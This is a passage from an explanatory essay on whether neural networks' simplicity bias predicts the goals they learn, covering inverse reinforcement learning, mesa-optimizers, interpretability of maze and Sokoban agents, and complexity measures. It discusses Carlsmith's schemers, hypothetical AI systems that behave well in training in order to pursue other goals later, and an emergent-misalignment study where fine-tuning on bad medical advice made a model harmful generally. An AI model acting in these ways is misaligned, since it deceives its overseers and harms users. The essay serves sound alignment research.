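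If the planner is known, the inequality can give a useful lower bound on the complexity of the reward function. Suppose the environment takes 2,000 bits, the planner takes 500, and the policy's true complexity is 10,000. The reward function must then take at least about 7,500 bits, minus the unknown constant. Someone with good reason to think that a system plans well using a short planning program could therefore conclude that sufficiently complex behaviour requires a complex goal.

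In practice, even this is hard to use, because the argument needs a lower bound on K(π) and a compressor gives only an upper bound. A policy that compresses to 10,000 bits may have a true complexity of a few hundred, as in the computer-generated maze. So the goal behind a policy may be simple or complex, however well the policy compresses.

The same limits apply to probabilities. All five pairs in the table share one policy, so as explanations of the network's behaviour they have the same probability and the same upper bound on it. The bound does not make "wants to reach the target" more likely than "wants to avoid it and plans backwards".

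### Ways to narrow the goal down

The most common remedy is to assume that the agent is nearly rational. This rules out most of the problematic planners, including the one that always acts against its own goal, and leaves only ambiguities such as rescaling and potential shaping. But people violate this assumption in known ways. If the model allows only random errors, a repeated mistake will look like a preference. Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as impatience, and infer them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention an early attempt that starts from a noisily rational planner, then adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

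The assumption that a trained agent is near-rational is safer on its training levels, where training rewards good play, than on new levels, where the question of goals arises. An agent that runs past a moved coin may not have the coin as its goal, or it may have that goal but fail to recognise the coin in an unfamiliar place. Langosco and colleagues' comparison between a goal and a fixed device also depends on a model of how an agent with a goal would act.

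Observing the agent in more environments helps with a different part of the problem. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that comes only from how the reward function is written, such as its scale, from ambiguity that further experiments could remove. If an observer can choose any environments and see the agent's best policy in each, the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision. In the corridor, each environment could have a different hatch in every cell, giving about a thousand yes-or-no choices at once. About ten environments might then be enough to recover most of the 10,230 bits. In a simple maze, Amin and Singh's method did much better than methods that use observations from only one environment.

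Later results have weaker requirements. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses a series of tasks to infer rewards that carry over to new tasks. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that randomise their actions in a particular known way, and shows that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward function up to a constant. The environments must differ in how actions lead to new states or in how strongly the agent discounts the future, and some pairs don't differ enough.

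All of these methods assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. Adding environments need not expose a degenerate planner. It would expose one that follows a table, because the table grows with every new maze while the shortest-path planner stays at 500 bits. But a degenerate planner can instead contain the sensible pair, work out what that pair would do in each new maze, and do the same. Its complexity therefore stays within a few bits of the sensible pair's, however many mazes the observer adds. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann say that observing the agent in many tasks need not resolve the ambiguity they describe.

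Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely judge what others want and where others go wrong, and they often agree. If neither behaviour nor simplicity can settle these questions, people must share some further assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data, but they don't provide one. It is also unclear how well human assumptions would apply to a neural network, whose mistakes may be unlike any that people make.

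The remaining possibility is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who calls Bob's bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win money, or she may be in love with Bob and want him to win. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, although their goals are opposite, and anyone who can read the code can tell which Alice is playing for money. But the reader has to trust that names in the code such as "card estimate" and "player estimate" are accurate, and a trained network's parameters have no such names.

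## Can the phenotype be an objective represented inside the network?

The two programs for Alice made the same call, but they differed inside. If a network's goal is also part of its internal workings, that part could be the phenotype instead of the network's behaviour. The usual version of this proposal divides a trained network into a world model, which represents how its surroundings work; a search or planning procedure, which uses the world model to compare possible actions; and an objective, which scores the results. For the coin agent, the objective might be a score for touching the coin or for reaching the right-hand end. Simplicity-bias theory would then have to predict how probable each objective is.

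The proposal draws mostly on Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through parameter values. If training finds a network that also searches in this way, they call that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

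The behavioural objective is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has one, since we can score it 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. But a bottle cap has no mesa-objective because it doesn't search for anything. Whether a system has a mesa-objective depends on the algorithm it runs, so two systems can behave identically even though only one of them has a mesa-objective.

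### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues argue from compression. Suppose a network has to output the route through one long maze. A list of every turn would be long, while a general program for finding routes through mazes is fairly short. If training favours short descriptions, it may produce the general program even though only one maze is used in training.

This argument is about the length of the whole program, which includes the search, the world model and the objective, so it doesn't show that the objective must be short. An objective that also rewards useful steps along the way is longer, but it can work with a cruder search. The evidence on random networks doesn't show that search is likely either. A network that searches and a network that follows stored rules have the same phenotype under the parameter-function map if they compute the same policy. To compare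 how likely they are, someone would have to count the parameter settings that produce that policy by search and by stored rules.

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of when search is worthwhile. Training has P bits of optimisation power, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The environment has N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. A network that can do x bits of search in every situation costs f(x) of the P bits, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets a total of

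(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Suppose P is 1,000 and a search worth 10 bits costs 200 (these numbers are invented). With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without the search and 90 with it. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without the search and 18 with it. Search is therefore worthwhile when N is above f(x)/x, which is 20 here.

The model leaves out whether training can find the search algorithm. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may be no use. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this obstacle, and they also expect that any pressure to compute quickly would work against search.

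### Many heuristics and no single goal

The main alternative is that a trained network is a collection of heuristics that become active in particular situations. A coin agent could have one rule for jumping over lava, another for avoiding monsters and another for moving right when nothing is in the way. Together, these rules could make the agent play very well without any part of the network scoring the results.

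People who expect a network to learn separate rules rather than search argue that searching before every action wastes computation, since the network could store what worked before. They add that many networks pass each input through a fixed number of layers, so they can't repeat a step as often as they need to. A search that takes a few lines in an ordinary programming language could therefore take a great many parameters in a network. People who expect search reply that a long list of rules isn't compact either, and that a compact system that can solve varied problems probably has some general method for solving them.

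A network could also have a general procedure that sets its objective to suit the situation. This procedure may be shorter than a long list of objectives, just as a search procedure may be shorter than a long list of plans. A preference for short programs could therefore lead to goals that change with the context. The phenotype would then be the procedure, and examining the network in a single situation would reveal only one of the objectives it sets.

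### The same behaviour with different internals

Using a stored objective as the phenotype requires a readout, a procedure that takes a network's parameters and returns a description of its goal. The derivation of the 2018 bound assumes that a map gives an output for every input, but many networks may have no stored objective. The readout could return "no goal" for those networks. The bound would still hold for the rest, because anyone with the readout could leave the networks without a goal out of the table of probabilities and rescale what remains. But the readout would need a rule for borderline cases, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer.

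Stored goals also can't be treated as groups of policies, because networks with the same policy may store different goals. The table gives hypothetical shares of networks that all play well on CoinRun's training levels.

| Behaviour when the coin is moved | Coin stored as the goal | Right-hand end stored as the goal | No stored goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Runs past the coin | 5% | 20% | 40% |

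Most of these networks run past the coin, even though the coin is the most common stored goal. The 5% that store the coin as a goal but still run past it may not recognise it. Evidence that simple policies are common therefore doesn't show that simple stored goals are common.

Networks that compute the same function can differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from sets of 15. The second had the same architecture but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it with stochastic gradient descent until its picture was effectively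 identical.

Kumar and colleagues also drew a picture of how each internal unit responds to every pixel. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early, and there are only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the inner layers are a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides seem to become symmetric only at the output. Changing single weights altered the mouth's height or made the skull wink in the bred network, but produced meaningless distortions in the trained one. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation" because it splits one concept into several pieces and mixes them with unrelated concepts.

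The study is about pictures, and neither network has anything like a goal. It has only a few such examples, and its evidence from large models is much weaker. For instance, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but was wrong about chickens, ducks and geese in all three. Still, the skulls show that a readout might find a single stored objective in one network and only scattered pieces in another with exactly the same behaviour.

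### A readout with a dictionary in it

The map from parameters to goals must also be much simpler than the goals themselves. Let r stand for the readout together with the network's architecture and size, and let g be the goal it returns. The argument behind the 2018 bound then gives

P(g) ≤ 2^(−K(g|r)+O(1))

Here K(g|r), the complexity of g given r, is close to K(g) only if r takes few bits compared with g.

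Suppose the readout contains a dictionary of 131,072 (2^17) human concepts and describes goals as entries in it. Naming any entry takes at most 17 bits, whether it is "coin" or "justice", although defining justice from scratch would take far more. The theory therefore puts a similarly high ceiling on the probability of both goals. A goal with no entry, such as touching whatever was yellow on the previous screen, takes several entries to describe, so its ceiling will usually be lower, even if a network can compute it easily.

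A readout with a large dictionary thus limits only a goal's complexity relative to that dictionary, and changing the dictionary could change which goals count as simple, even if the networks stayed the same. This is an inference from the theory's conditions, as the 2018 paper didn't consider readouts of goals.

Without the dictionary, the readout could return something like "whatever raises the activity of unit 4,017", but that unit may do unrelated things in different networks. Two networks that both pursue coins would usually get different descriptions, so hardly any networks would share a phenotype, and the map would fail the redundancy condition. The map therefore has to include a rule for deciding when two networks have the same goal.

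### A maze network and its cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

Mini and colleagues predicted whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated at a fork. They used three distances: the straight line from the corner to the cheese, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after controlling for the number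 of steps. An agent that planned its way to the cheese should care only about the steps, so the agent's behavior looks more like a heuristic that nearby cheese activates. It could also come from a planner that misjudges distances.

About halfway through the network, its activations (the values that its units take for a particular input) form 128 grids, called channels. The researchers found 11 channels whose high values track the cheese's location in the maze. They then replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

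They could also steer the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, although some places were hard to send it to. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability per step of following the route to a chosen square was 0.647, rising to 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the cheese worked even better, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

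Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal. But the channels hold the cheese's location, a fact about the maze, so editing them may simply give the agent a false belief. Similarly, moving the pin on a driver's map changes where the driver goes but not what the driver wants. In another experiment that fits this reading, they subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, and the agent often behaved as if it couldn't see the cheese. The agent's attraction to cheese must depend on how the rest of the network uses these channels.

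The study is still good evidence against a single fixed goal. An accurate description of this agent would have to include the cheese, the corner, and a rule for when each attracts it. That description is longer than a description of either goal alone.

### Plans for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. They used one set of linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the network's activations, to predict for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These did far better than probes that used only the board. The predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from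 boxes to targets, and the predictions became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

The researchers then built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They changed the activations to make the probes predict the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of the first set and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of the second. Random changes of similar size produced the long route in at most 34% of levels.

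These experiments show that the network contains plans and that the plans affect what it does. They don't show that it also represents a goal, because an agent on the longer route was still putting boxes on targets. A related study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), has the same limitation. Its probes decoded an agent's position, the goal's location and a series of planned moves, all of which could belong to a world model or a plan.

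In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues came closer to finding an objective in a network of the same type. They inspected its 96 channels by hand and found 59 that hold planned routes. Erasing the information these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

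Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the weights build a plan. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along a route and remove it, so another route can replace it. If two routes are possible for the same box, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function, a measure of how good each move is.

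They make a strong case that the network searches, but its exact objective is harder to identify. In training, the agent lost 0.1 reward for every step, so shorter solutions scored better. The values in the route channels don't reflect this penalty. The agent tends to take short routes only because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. A readout based on the stored values would therefore return "put the boxes on the targets", while one that included how routes grow might add "in as few steps as possible".

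The network can also favour pushing down over pushing right when two routes are equally good. It seems odd to call this preference part of its goal, but nothing in the parameters identifies it as a quirk of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating a planner from a reward function therefore remains even when researchers understand much of the algorithm.

### Goals that come from the prompt

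Researchers can ask a language model to describe a goal in words. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a model with 32 billion parameters coding tasks with two to four steps, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) whose outputs carry the next step. They added these outputs to a second run of the same model, whose prompt asked which operation was under way but contained nothing about the task. When they took the outputs three tokens (short pieces of text) before the code for the next step began, over 90% of the model's descriptions matched that step.

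The same outputs could also make the model carry out the step in another programming language, which is a stronger result than a correlation. But the model could still usually do the next step when the researchers stopped the 122 heads from reading the task. Its performance fell sharply only when they did this to 250 heads, so the network has more than one way to pass on the same information.

The next step stays recognisable in the heads' outputs while the model writes the code for it, although the signal weakens toward the end. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt, comparing it with the code written so far and working out what remains, rather than storing the step once and carrying it forward. In one experiment, they replaced what the 250 heads read from the task description with information from a different task. The model then carried out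 the different task's next step about 94% of the time.

This representation acts somewhat like a goal, because it comes before the action and can lead to it in several ways. But it can't be a phenotype of the parameters alone, because the same parameters give a different goal when the prompt changes. A researcher could fix one prompt as part of the map, or treat the rule from prompts to goals as the phenotype. Neither approach would directly reveal a goal that the model pursues whatever the prompt asks for.

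The method also shows how a readout can include a dictionary without anyone noticing. The model describes its own activations, so its knowledge of English is part of the genotype and adds nothing to the map. But two models may describe the same goal in different words, and a random network would produce only gibberish. Sen Sharma and colleagues used another large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge whether a description matched the code. If we use a judge like this to determine which goals are the same, all its information about human concepts becomes part of the map, making the map far more complex than a one-sentence goal.

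### Narrow and general misalignment

The studies above look for a goal in a finished network. *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, a 2025 forum post, instead examines why training produces one solution and not another. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which further training on one kind of harmful answer makes a language model give harmful answers on many subjects. The researchers trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

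Training the model to give bad advice only about medicine was difficult. The team mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. General misalignment disappeared at a ratio of one to twelve, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The team succeeded by penalizing any change in the model's answers on other subjects. With this narrow solution, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

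They compared the narrow and general solutions in three versions, each with a small set of new parameters added to one layer, and made three measurements:

- *Efficiency* means fitting the training data well with a small change to the model. They scaled the new parameters up and down and measured the loss, or error on the training data, at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss and typically needed a smaller change to do so.
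- *Stability* means that the fit survives disturbance. They replaced the new parameters x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets its share. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in every version.
- *Reversion* tests whether the narrow solution lasts. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned again.

The stability result is connected to simplicity bias because a solution that tolerates more noise has more nearby parameter settings that also fit the data, so it may take up more of the parameter space. But noise tolerance measures only the region around one solution, not the total share of parameter settings that produce the same behavior.

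Efficiency is further from Kolmogorov complexity because it measures the size of a change to a particular chat model. The general solution needed a smaller change to the parameters than the narrow one, but changed the model's answers about twice as much. Earlier training had presumably given the model an efficient representation of misalignment in general, though the post does not explain why. "Be harmful" may be simple for this model as "justice" is simple for someone with the dictionary.

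The general solution also fits the medical data better, which is surprising. In the comments, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow solution must detect whether a question is medical, and that occasional failures are heavily penalised. Another commenter doubts this because models are good at recognising medical questions. A third notes that the bad advice came from a language model given a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. Learning to follow that instruction everywhere may be easier than learning to follow it only for medicine.

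None of these measurements identifies an objective inside the model. A general tendency to give harmful answers could come from a stored goal of causing harm, from imitating a malicious character, or from many heuristics that changed together. The post gives good evidence that training favours one pattern of behaviour over another, but it doesn't show which of these causes produces the behaviour.

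## How could the complexity of a goal be measured?

Suppose a researcher had solved all these problems and knew that one agent pursues the coin while another pursues the right-hand end of the level. The researcher would still need a measure of complexity to tell which goal is simpler. Some measures apply to the function a network computes, others to how the network implements it, and a few to the goal alone. These measures can rank the same two agents differently.

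### Three meanings of "simple"

In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith separates three meanings of "simplicity". The essay is part of a 2023 report on schemers, which are hypothetical systems that behave well in training so they can pursue a different goal later.

The first measure is re-writing simplicity, which is the length of the program someone would get by working out which algorithm a network's weights carry out and rewriting it in a programming language such as Python. The shorter the program, the simpler the algorithm. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity, but it measures an implementation, so the program has to follow the network's own method. Kolmogorov complexity allows any program that computes the function. If a network sorts numbers in a roundabout way, re-writing simplicity counts the roundabout program, even if a shorter one gives the same results. The measure also depends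 on the programming language, and Carlsmith doubts that one can always ignore the resulting constant.

Parameter simplicity, the second meaning, depends on how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Like the first, it measures an implementation. Carlsmith mostly uses this meaning because it doesn't require a choice of programming language, and because parameters are a resource that training has to work with. An algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks, which could raise the network's reward. He leaves open how to count the parameters, which is hard when one serves several purposes.

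In the third meaning, trivial simplicity, "simple" means "probable". Suppose a town has a thousand people, half of them men, and each is equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" then needs one bit of evidence. If ten of the men have brown hair and a dog, "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" needs almost seven bits. Anything with a probability can be simple in this sense, including a function, an implementation or a goal. But Occam's razor then becomes true by definition, so it can't explain why training finds one goal more often than another.

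Hubinger separates the complexity of a goal from that of the whole network with a toy model that adds up the complexity of the world model, the optimisation procedure and the goal. If the first two are the same in every system, any difference in total complexity must come from the goal. Carlsmith doubts this assumption, because agents with different goals may need different kinds of reasoning, which could take parameters of their own. The assumption may also fail in the coin game, because an agent that goes to the coin has to find it on the screen, while an agent that goes right may have a world model with no coins in it.

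### What a concept costs

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a concept such as "honesty" could take. He starts from language models like GPT-4, which he assumes have about a trillion parameters. If at most 1% of these represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes about

(1% of 10^12) / 10^4 = 10^6 parameters

A goal that doesn't involve honesty could save at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the network. Carlsmith considers the estimate conservative, since a large English dictionary has about 500,000 words.

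The 1% is a guess, and 10% would give ten million parameters per concept. The division also assumes that each concept has its own parameters. If the 10,000 concepts instead shared 9 billion parameters and each added 100,000 more, the total would still be 10 billion and the average would still be a million per concept. But a network that represented only honesty would need just over 9 billion parameters, while a network that already had the other concepts would need only 100,000 more to represent honesty.

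### Complexity given a world model

For an agent that already understands its surroundings, the additional cost is the relevant one. Write K(g|W) for the conditional complexity of a goal g given a world model W, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs g when it can use W for free. The complexity of the two together is, up to a comparatively small term,

K(W, g) ≈ K(W) + K(g|W)

If two agents have the same world model W, their complexity can differ only in K(g|W), the complexity of the goal g given W. An agent that needs the concept of honesty to predict people's behavior has to represent it whether or not honesty is its goal.

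Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be the more complicated concept to learn, but once an agent has both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters than pursuing pleasure. The goal could be a pointer, something like "go for that", to a concept in the agent's world model, without storing the concept a second time.

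Pointers to simple concepts might still be shorter. Carlsmith imagines a database in which the concepts that take the fewest parameters come first. Pleasure takes 23 parameters and is the 15th entry, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and is the 125,355th. A concept's address is its position in the database, so the address for wabi-sabi is a longer number and takes more bits. He offers this only as an illustration, since it assumes that networks store concepts in a particular way. The table shows how many bits his two addresses would take in a database of 2^50 concepts, depending on how the network writes them.

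| Way of writing the address | 15th concept | 125,355th concept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of bits for every concept | 50 bits | 50 bits | 0 |
| Binary number | 4 bits | 17 bits | 13 |
| Binary number with its length marked in front | 7 bits | 33 bits | 26 |
| Tally, with one mark for each place in the list | 15 bits | 125,355 bits | 125,340 |

Carlsmith's second estimate uses a database of 2^50 concepts (about 10^15) that could become goals, so a 50-bit address is enough for each. If the network's encoding is about this efficient and each bit takes one parameter, a goal with an average address needs at most 50 more parameters than the goal with the shortest one. In a trillion-parameter network, 50 parameters are one part in twenty billion.

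The number of concepts matters little, because a thousand times as many would add only about 10 bits. The result depends mainly on how efficient the encoding is, since a tally would make the average address hundreds of trillions of bits long. The figure of 50 is also a maximum, because it compares an average address with one that takes no bits. If every address has 50 bits, no goal takes fewer bits to point to than any other. A network might also point to a concept with a list of 10,000 numbers specifying a pattern of activations. This would take far more than 50 parameters, but if every concept needed a list of the same length, the difference between goals would again be zero.

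The encoding can also change which goal has the shorter pointer. If more frequently used concepts got shorter addresses, an agent trained on coins might have a short address for "coin" even if the concept took many parameters to represent. The length of a pointer therefore measures a goal's complexity only relative to one world model and one way of addressing the concepts in it.

Fifty bits would matter in the simplicity-bias bound, even though 50 parameters are a negligible share of the network. If each bit halves the upper limit on a goal's probability, 50 bits lower that limit by a factor of about 10^15. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't imply such a large effect, because the bound has not been shown to apply to pointers, and a network may have many ways to implement the same pointer. But the small share of capacity doesn't rule one out.

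The estimate also assumes that the concept already exists when the goal forms. If an agent learned to go right before its network could recognise coins, switching its goal to the coin would have required learning the concept as well as the pointer to it.

### Is the bound circular?

Calling a concept "easy to point to" because networks tend to adopt it as a goal would be trivial simplicity again. This mistake is easy to make when nobody knows how a network addresses its concepts.

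A similar objection applies to simplicity-bias theory itself. The proof of the 2018 bound assigns short codes to the probable outputs. If a function counts as simple only because it has such a code, the claim that probable functions are simple is nearly circular.

The objection is largely right about the first form of the bound, which uses K(x|f,n). This form holds even for the random 32 × 32 matrix, because anyone who has the matrix can work out which outputs are common and assign them short codes.

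This objection doesn't apply to the experiments, which measured complexity by Lempel-Ziv compression. That measure uses no information about how often networks produce a string, so it could have been unrelated to probability, as it was for the random matrix. The correlations in the seven-input networks are therefore real findings that the definition of complexity didn't guarantee.

But these findings are about tables of answers. A similar test for goals would need a measure of goal complexity that researchers fix in advance and a large sample of networks whose goals they can identify. They could then check whether the most common goals are simple. Two measures that work well for functions might still give different results for goals, because many goals have descriptions short enough for the choice of description language to matter.

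The dish experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows how easily the circularity can return. Someone who knows that extra input layers made agents favour the dish could call the dish the simpler goal because more weights connect it to the agent's actions. Unless they had chosen that measure before the experiment, they would only be redescribing the result, not predicting it.

### Small weights and short programs

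Another independent measure is the overall size of a network's weights. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that, for one kind of network, the smallest weights that can compute a function f are closely related to the length of the shortest program for it:

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log2 K(f)

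Here θ is the list of weights, and ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to a fixed power p ≥ 1. Allowed weight values are spaced δ apart, and the minimum is over all networks of this kind that compute f. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If every weight is 0, δ or −δ, the left-hand side is the smallest possible number of non-zero weights.

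The proof has two halves:

1. Any network can be turned into a program that lists its non-zero weights and simulates it. If there are N of them, giving the position of each takes about log2 N bits, and its value takes comparatively few. The program therefore has about N log2 N bits, and since it can't be shorter than K(f), N can't be much smaller than K(f)/log2 K(f).
2. Any program can be stored in a network. Musat uses a large weight matrix that is mostly zeros and encodes the program in the positions of the non-zero entries. Each entry could be in a great many places, so it carries about log2 K(f) bits. A comparatively small part of the network then reads the program and runs it.

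The second half requires a network that can run any program, which an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers can't do. Musat therefore uses looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and gain one more position of memory each time. Each weight must also be limited to a fixed set of values (constant precision), because a weight with unlimited precision could hold unlimited information. Finally, f must give an output for every possible input.

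The theorem's measure applies to a function, since it is based on the network with the smallest weights among all those that compute f. A trained network may compute the same function with much larger weights. Musat also shows that a training objective with a suitable penalty on weight size has a global optimum that compresses the data about as well as possible when the task is very complex. But training may not find that optimum.

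The theorem also does not show that random weights favour short programs. Musat considers ever larger networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost all the networks never output anything. Musat leaves open whether the first case might still favour short programs in some other way. Simplicity-bias theory is about the share of all parameter settings that compute a function, and a function that one very small network can compute need not have a large share.

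The theorem is also too coarse to compare two goals. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size, but the matrix in Musat's construction would need about 376,000. For a billion bits, the figures are about 33 million and 97 million. The ratio between the two figures approaches 1 as programs get longer, but even a ratio within 0.1% of 1 would leave an uncertainty of about a million bits for a policy of a billion bits, which is too large to detect, say, a 50-bit difference between "get the coin" and "go right".

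### The room around a solution

The researchers who trained a model to give bad medical advice measured how well each solution tolerated noise. Singular learning theory has a more precise quantity of this kind, the learning coefficient λ. If a parameter setting fits the data as well as possible, the volume of nearby settings whose average error is higher by less than t shrinks roughly in proportion to t^λ as t decreases. A low λ therefore means relatively many nearby settings remain. Bushnaq's measure C uses the volume at one chosen tolerance, while λ describes how quickly the volume falls as the tolerance becomes stricter.

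In regular models, where every parameter has its own separate effect, λ is half the number of parameters. Redundant parameters lower λ, so Troiani and Murfet (2026) explain in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that it can serve as an effective parameter count. For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the total weight on the parameter settings near a solution is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), apart from a factor for how well they fit the data. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ gains weight relative to the other as n grows.

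Two solutions can have different learning coefficients even if they compute the same function. For example, suppose a network with two parameters, a and b, multiplies its input by ab², and the correct output is always zero. Both a = 0, b = 1 and a = 1, b = 0 are solutions. The squared error is proportional to a²b⁴, so it stays below t if a moves no more than about t^(1/2) from the first solution, or if b moves no more than about t^(1/4) from the second. The learning coefficients are therefore 1/2 and 1/4, and 10,000 examples favour the second solution by a factor of about 10, up to a constant. A network that used ab⁴ instead could compute all the same functions, but the second coefficient would be 1/8.

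So λ measures the complexity of an implementation within a particular architecture. A function that is simple by every other standard can still have a high λ in an architecture that represents it awkwardly.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, apply the same idea to computer programs. They represent programs as Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of computers. A universal Turing machine reads a description of another machine and simulates it, and they let it misread each entry in the description with some small probability. These probabilities can vary continuously, so every ordinary program becomes a point in a smooth parameter space and has a learning coefficient there. The coefficient depends on how misreadings affect the program's output, which in turn depends on how the program works. They therefore argue that a Bayesian learner can prefer one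 of two programs that always give the same answers.

Murfet and Troiani's direct comparison doesn't yet show such a preference. It uses two machines that check whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. One leaves the string unchanged and stays where it is when it finds an A, while the other erases letters and keeps moving. They calculated the coefficient for both machines for only one kind of misreading, and it was 1/2 for both.

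They studied the first machine more fully, running it for two steps on strings of one or two letters. There are 30 possible kinds of misreading, and for 24 of them, a single misreading never changes the answer. This matters because of a general result. If a program still gives the right answer after any C misreadings, and d kinds of misreading are allowed, then

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

With only those 24 kinds allowed, the coefficient is at most 6, whereas the general ceiling for 24 parameters is 12.

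This bound suggests that a longer program can have a lower λ than a shorter one. For example, a program that does each step three times and takes a majority vote is longer than one that does each step once, but it may tolerate more errors and so have a lower λ. Murfet and Troiani caution that this depends on which errors are possible, since the part of the program that counts the votes can also go wrong.

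The coefficient λ also depends on the universal machine. If the machine recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of running it, the structure of that part no longer affects λ. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the machine, but the invariance theorem limits the effect to a constant. Murfet and Troiani know of no similar theorem for the geometry of programs.

There is nevertheless a mathematical link between the two measures. Troiani and Murfet consider the probability M(X) that a universal machine with random input prints a series of n observations X. Its negative logarithm is the length of an ideal code for the data. They prove that, up to smaller terms,

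−log M(X) ≤ n × (average loss of the best parameters) + λ log n + constant

The idea is to build one program that draws a parameter setting at random, a few digits at a time, while printing simulated data. As the data accumulate, the program needs more digits to stay accurate. The constant accounts for describing the model, and the λ log n term accounts for choosing parameters precisely enough. With a million observations, that term is about 40 bits if λ is 2 and about 100 bits if λ is 5. The proof requires a computable model that gives every possible observation at least some fixed positive probability.

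This is an upper bound, so a low coefficient guarantees a fairly short code for the data, but a high one doesn't show that the data are complex, because a completely different model might describe them more briefly. The bound also limits the length of a code for the observations, not for the goal of the system that learned from them.

An advantage of the learning coefficient is that it could differ between two agents that behave identically but store different goals. Kolmogorov and Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measure functions, are the same for both agents. But the learning coefficient covers the whole network, including its world model and planner, so researchers could attribute a difference to the goal only if the two networks were alike in everything else.

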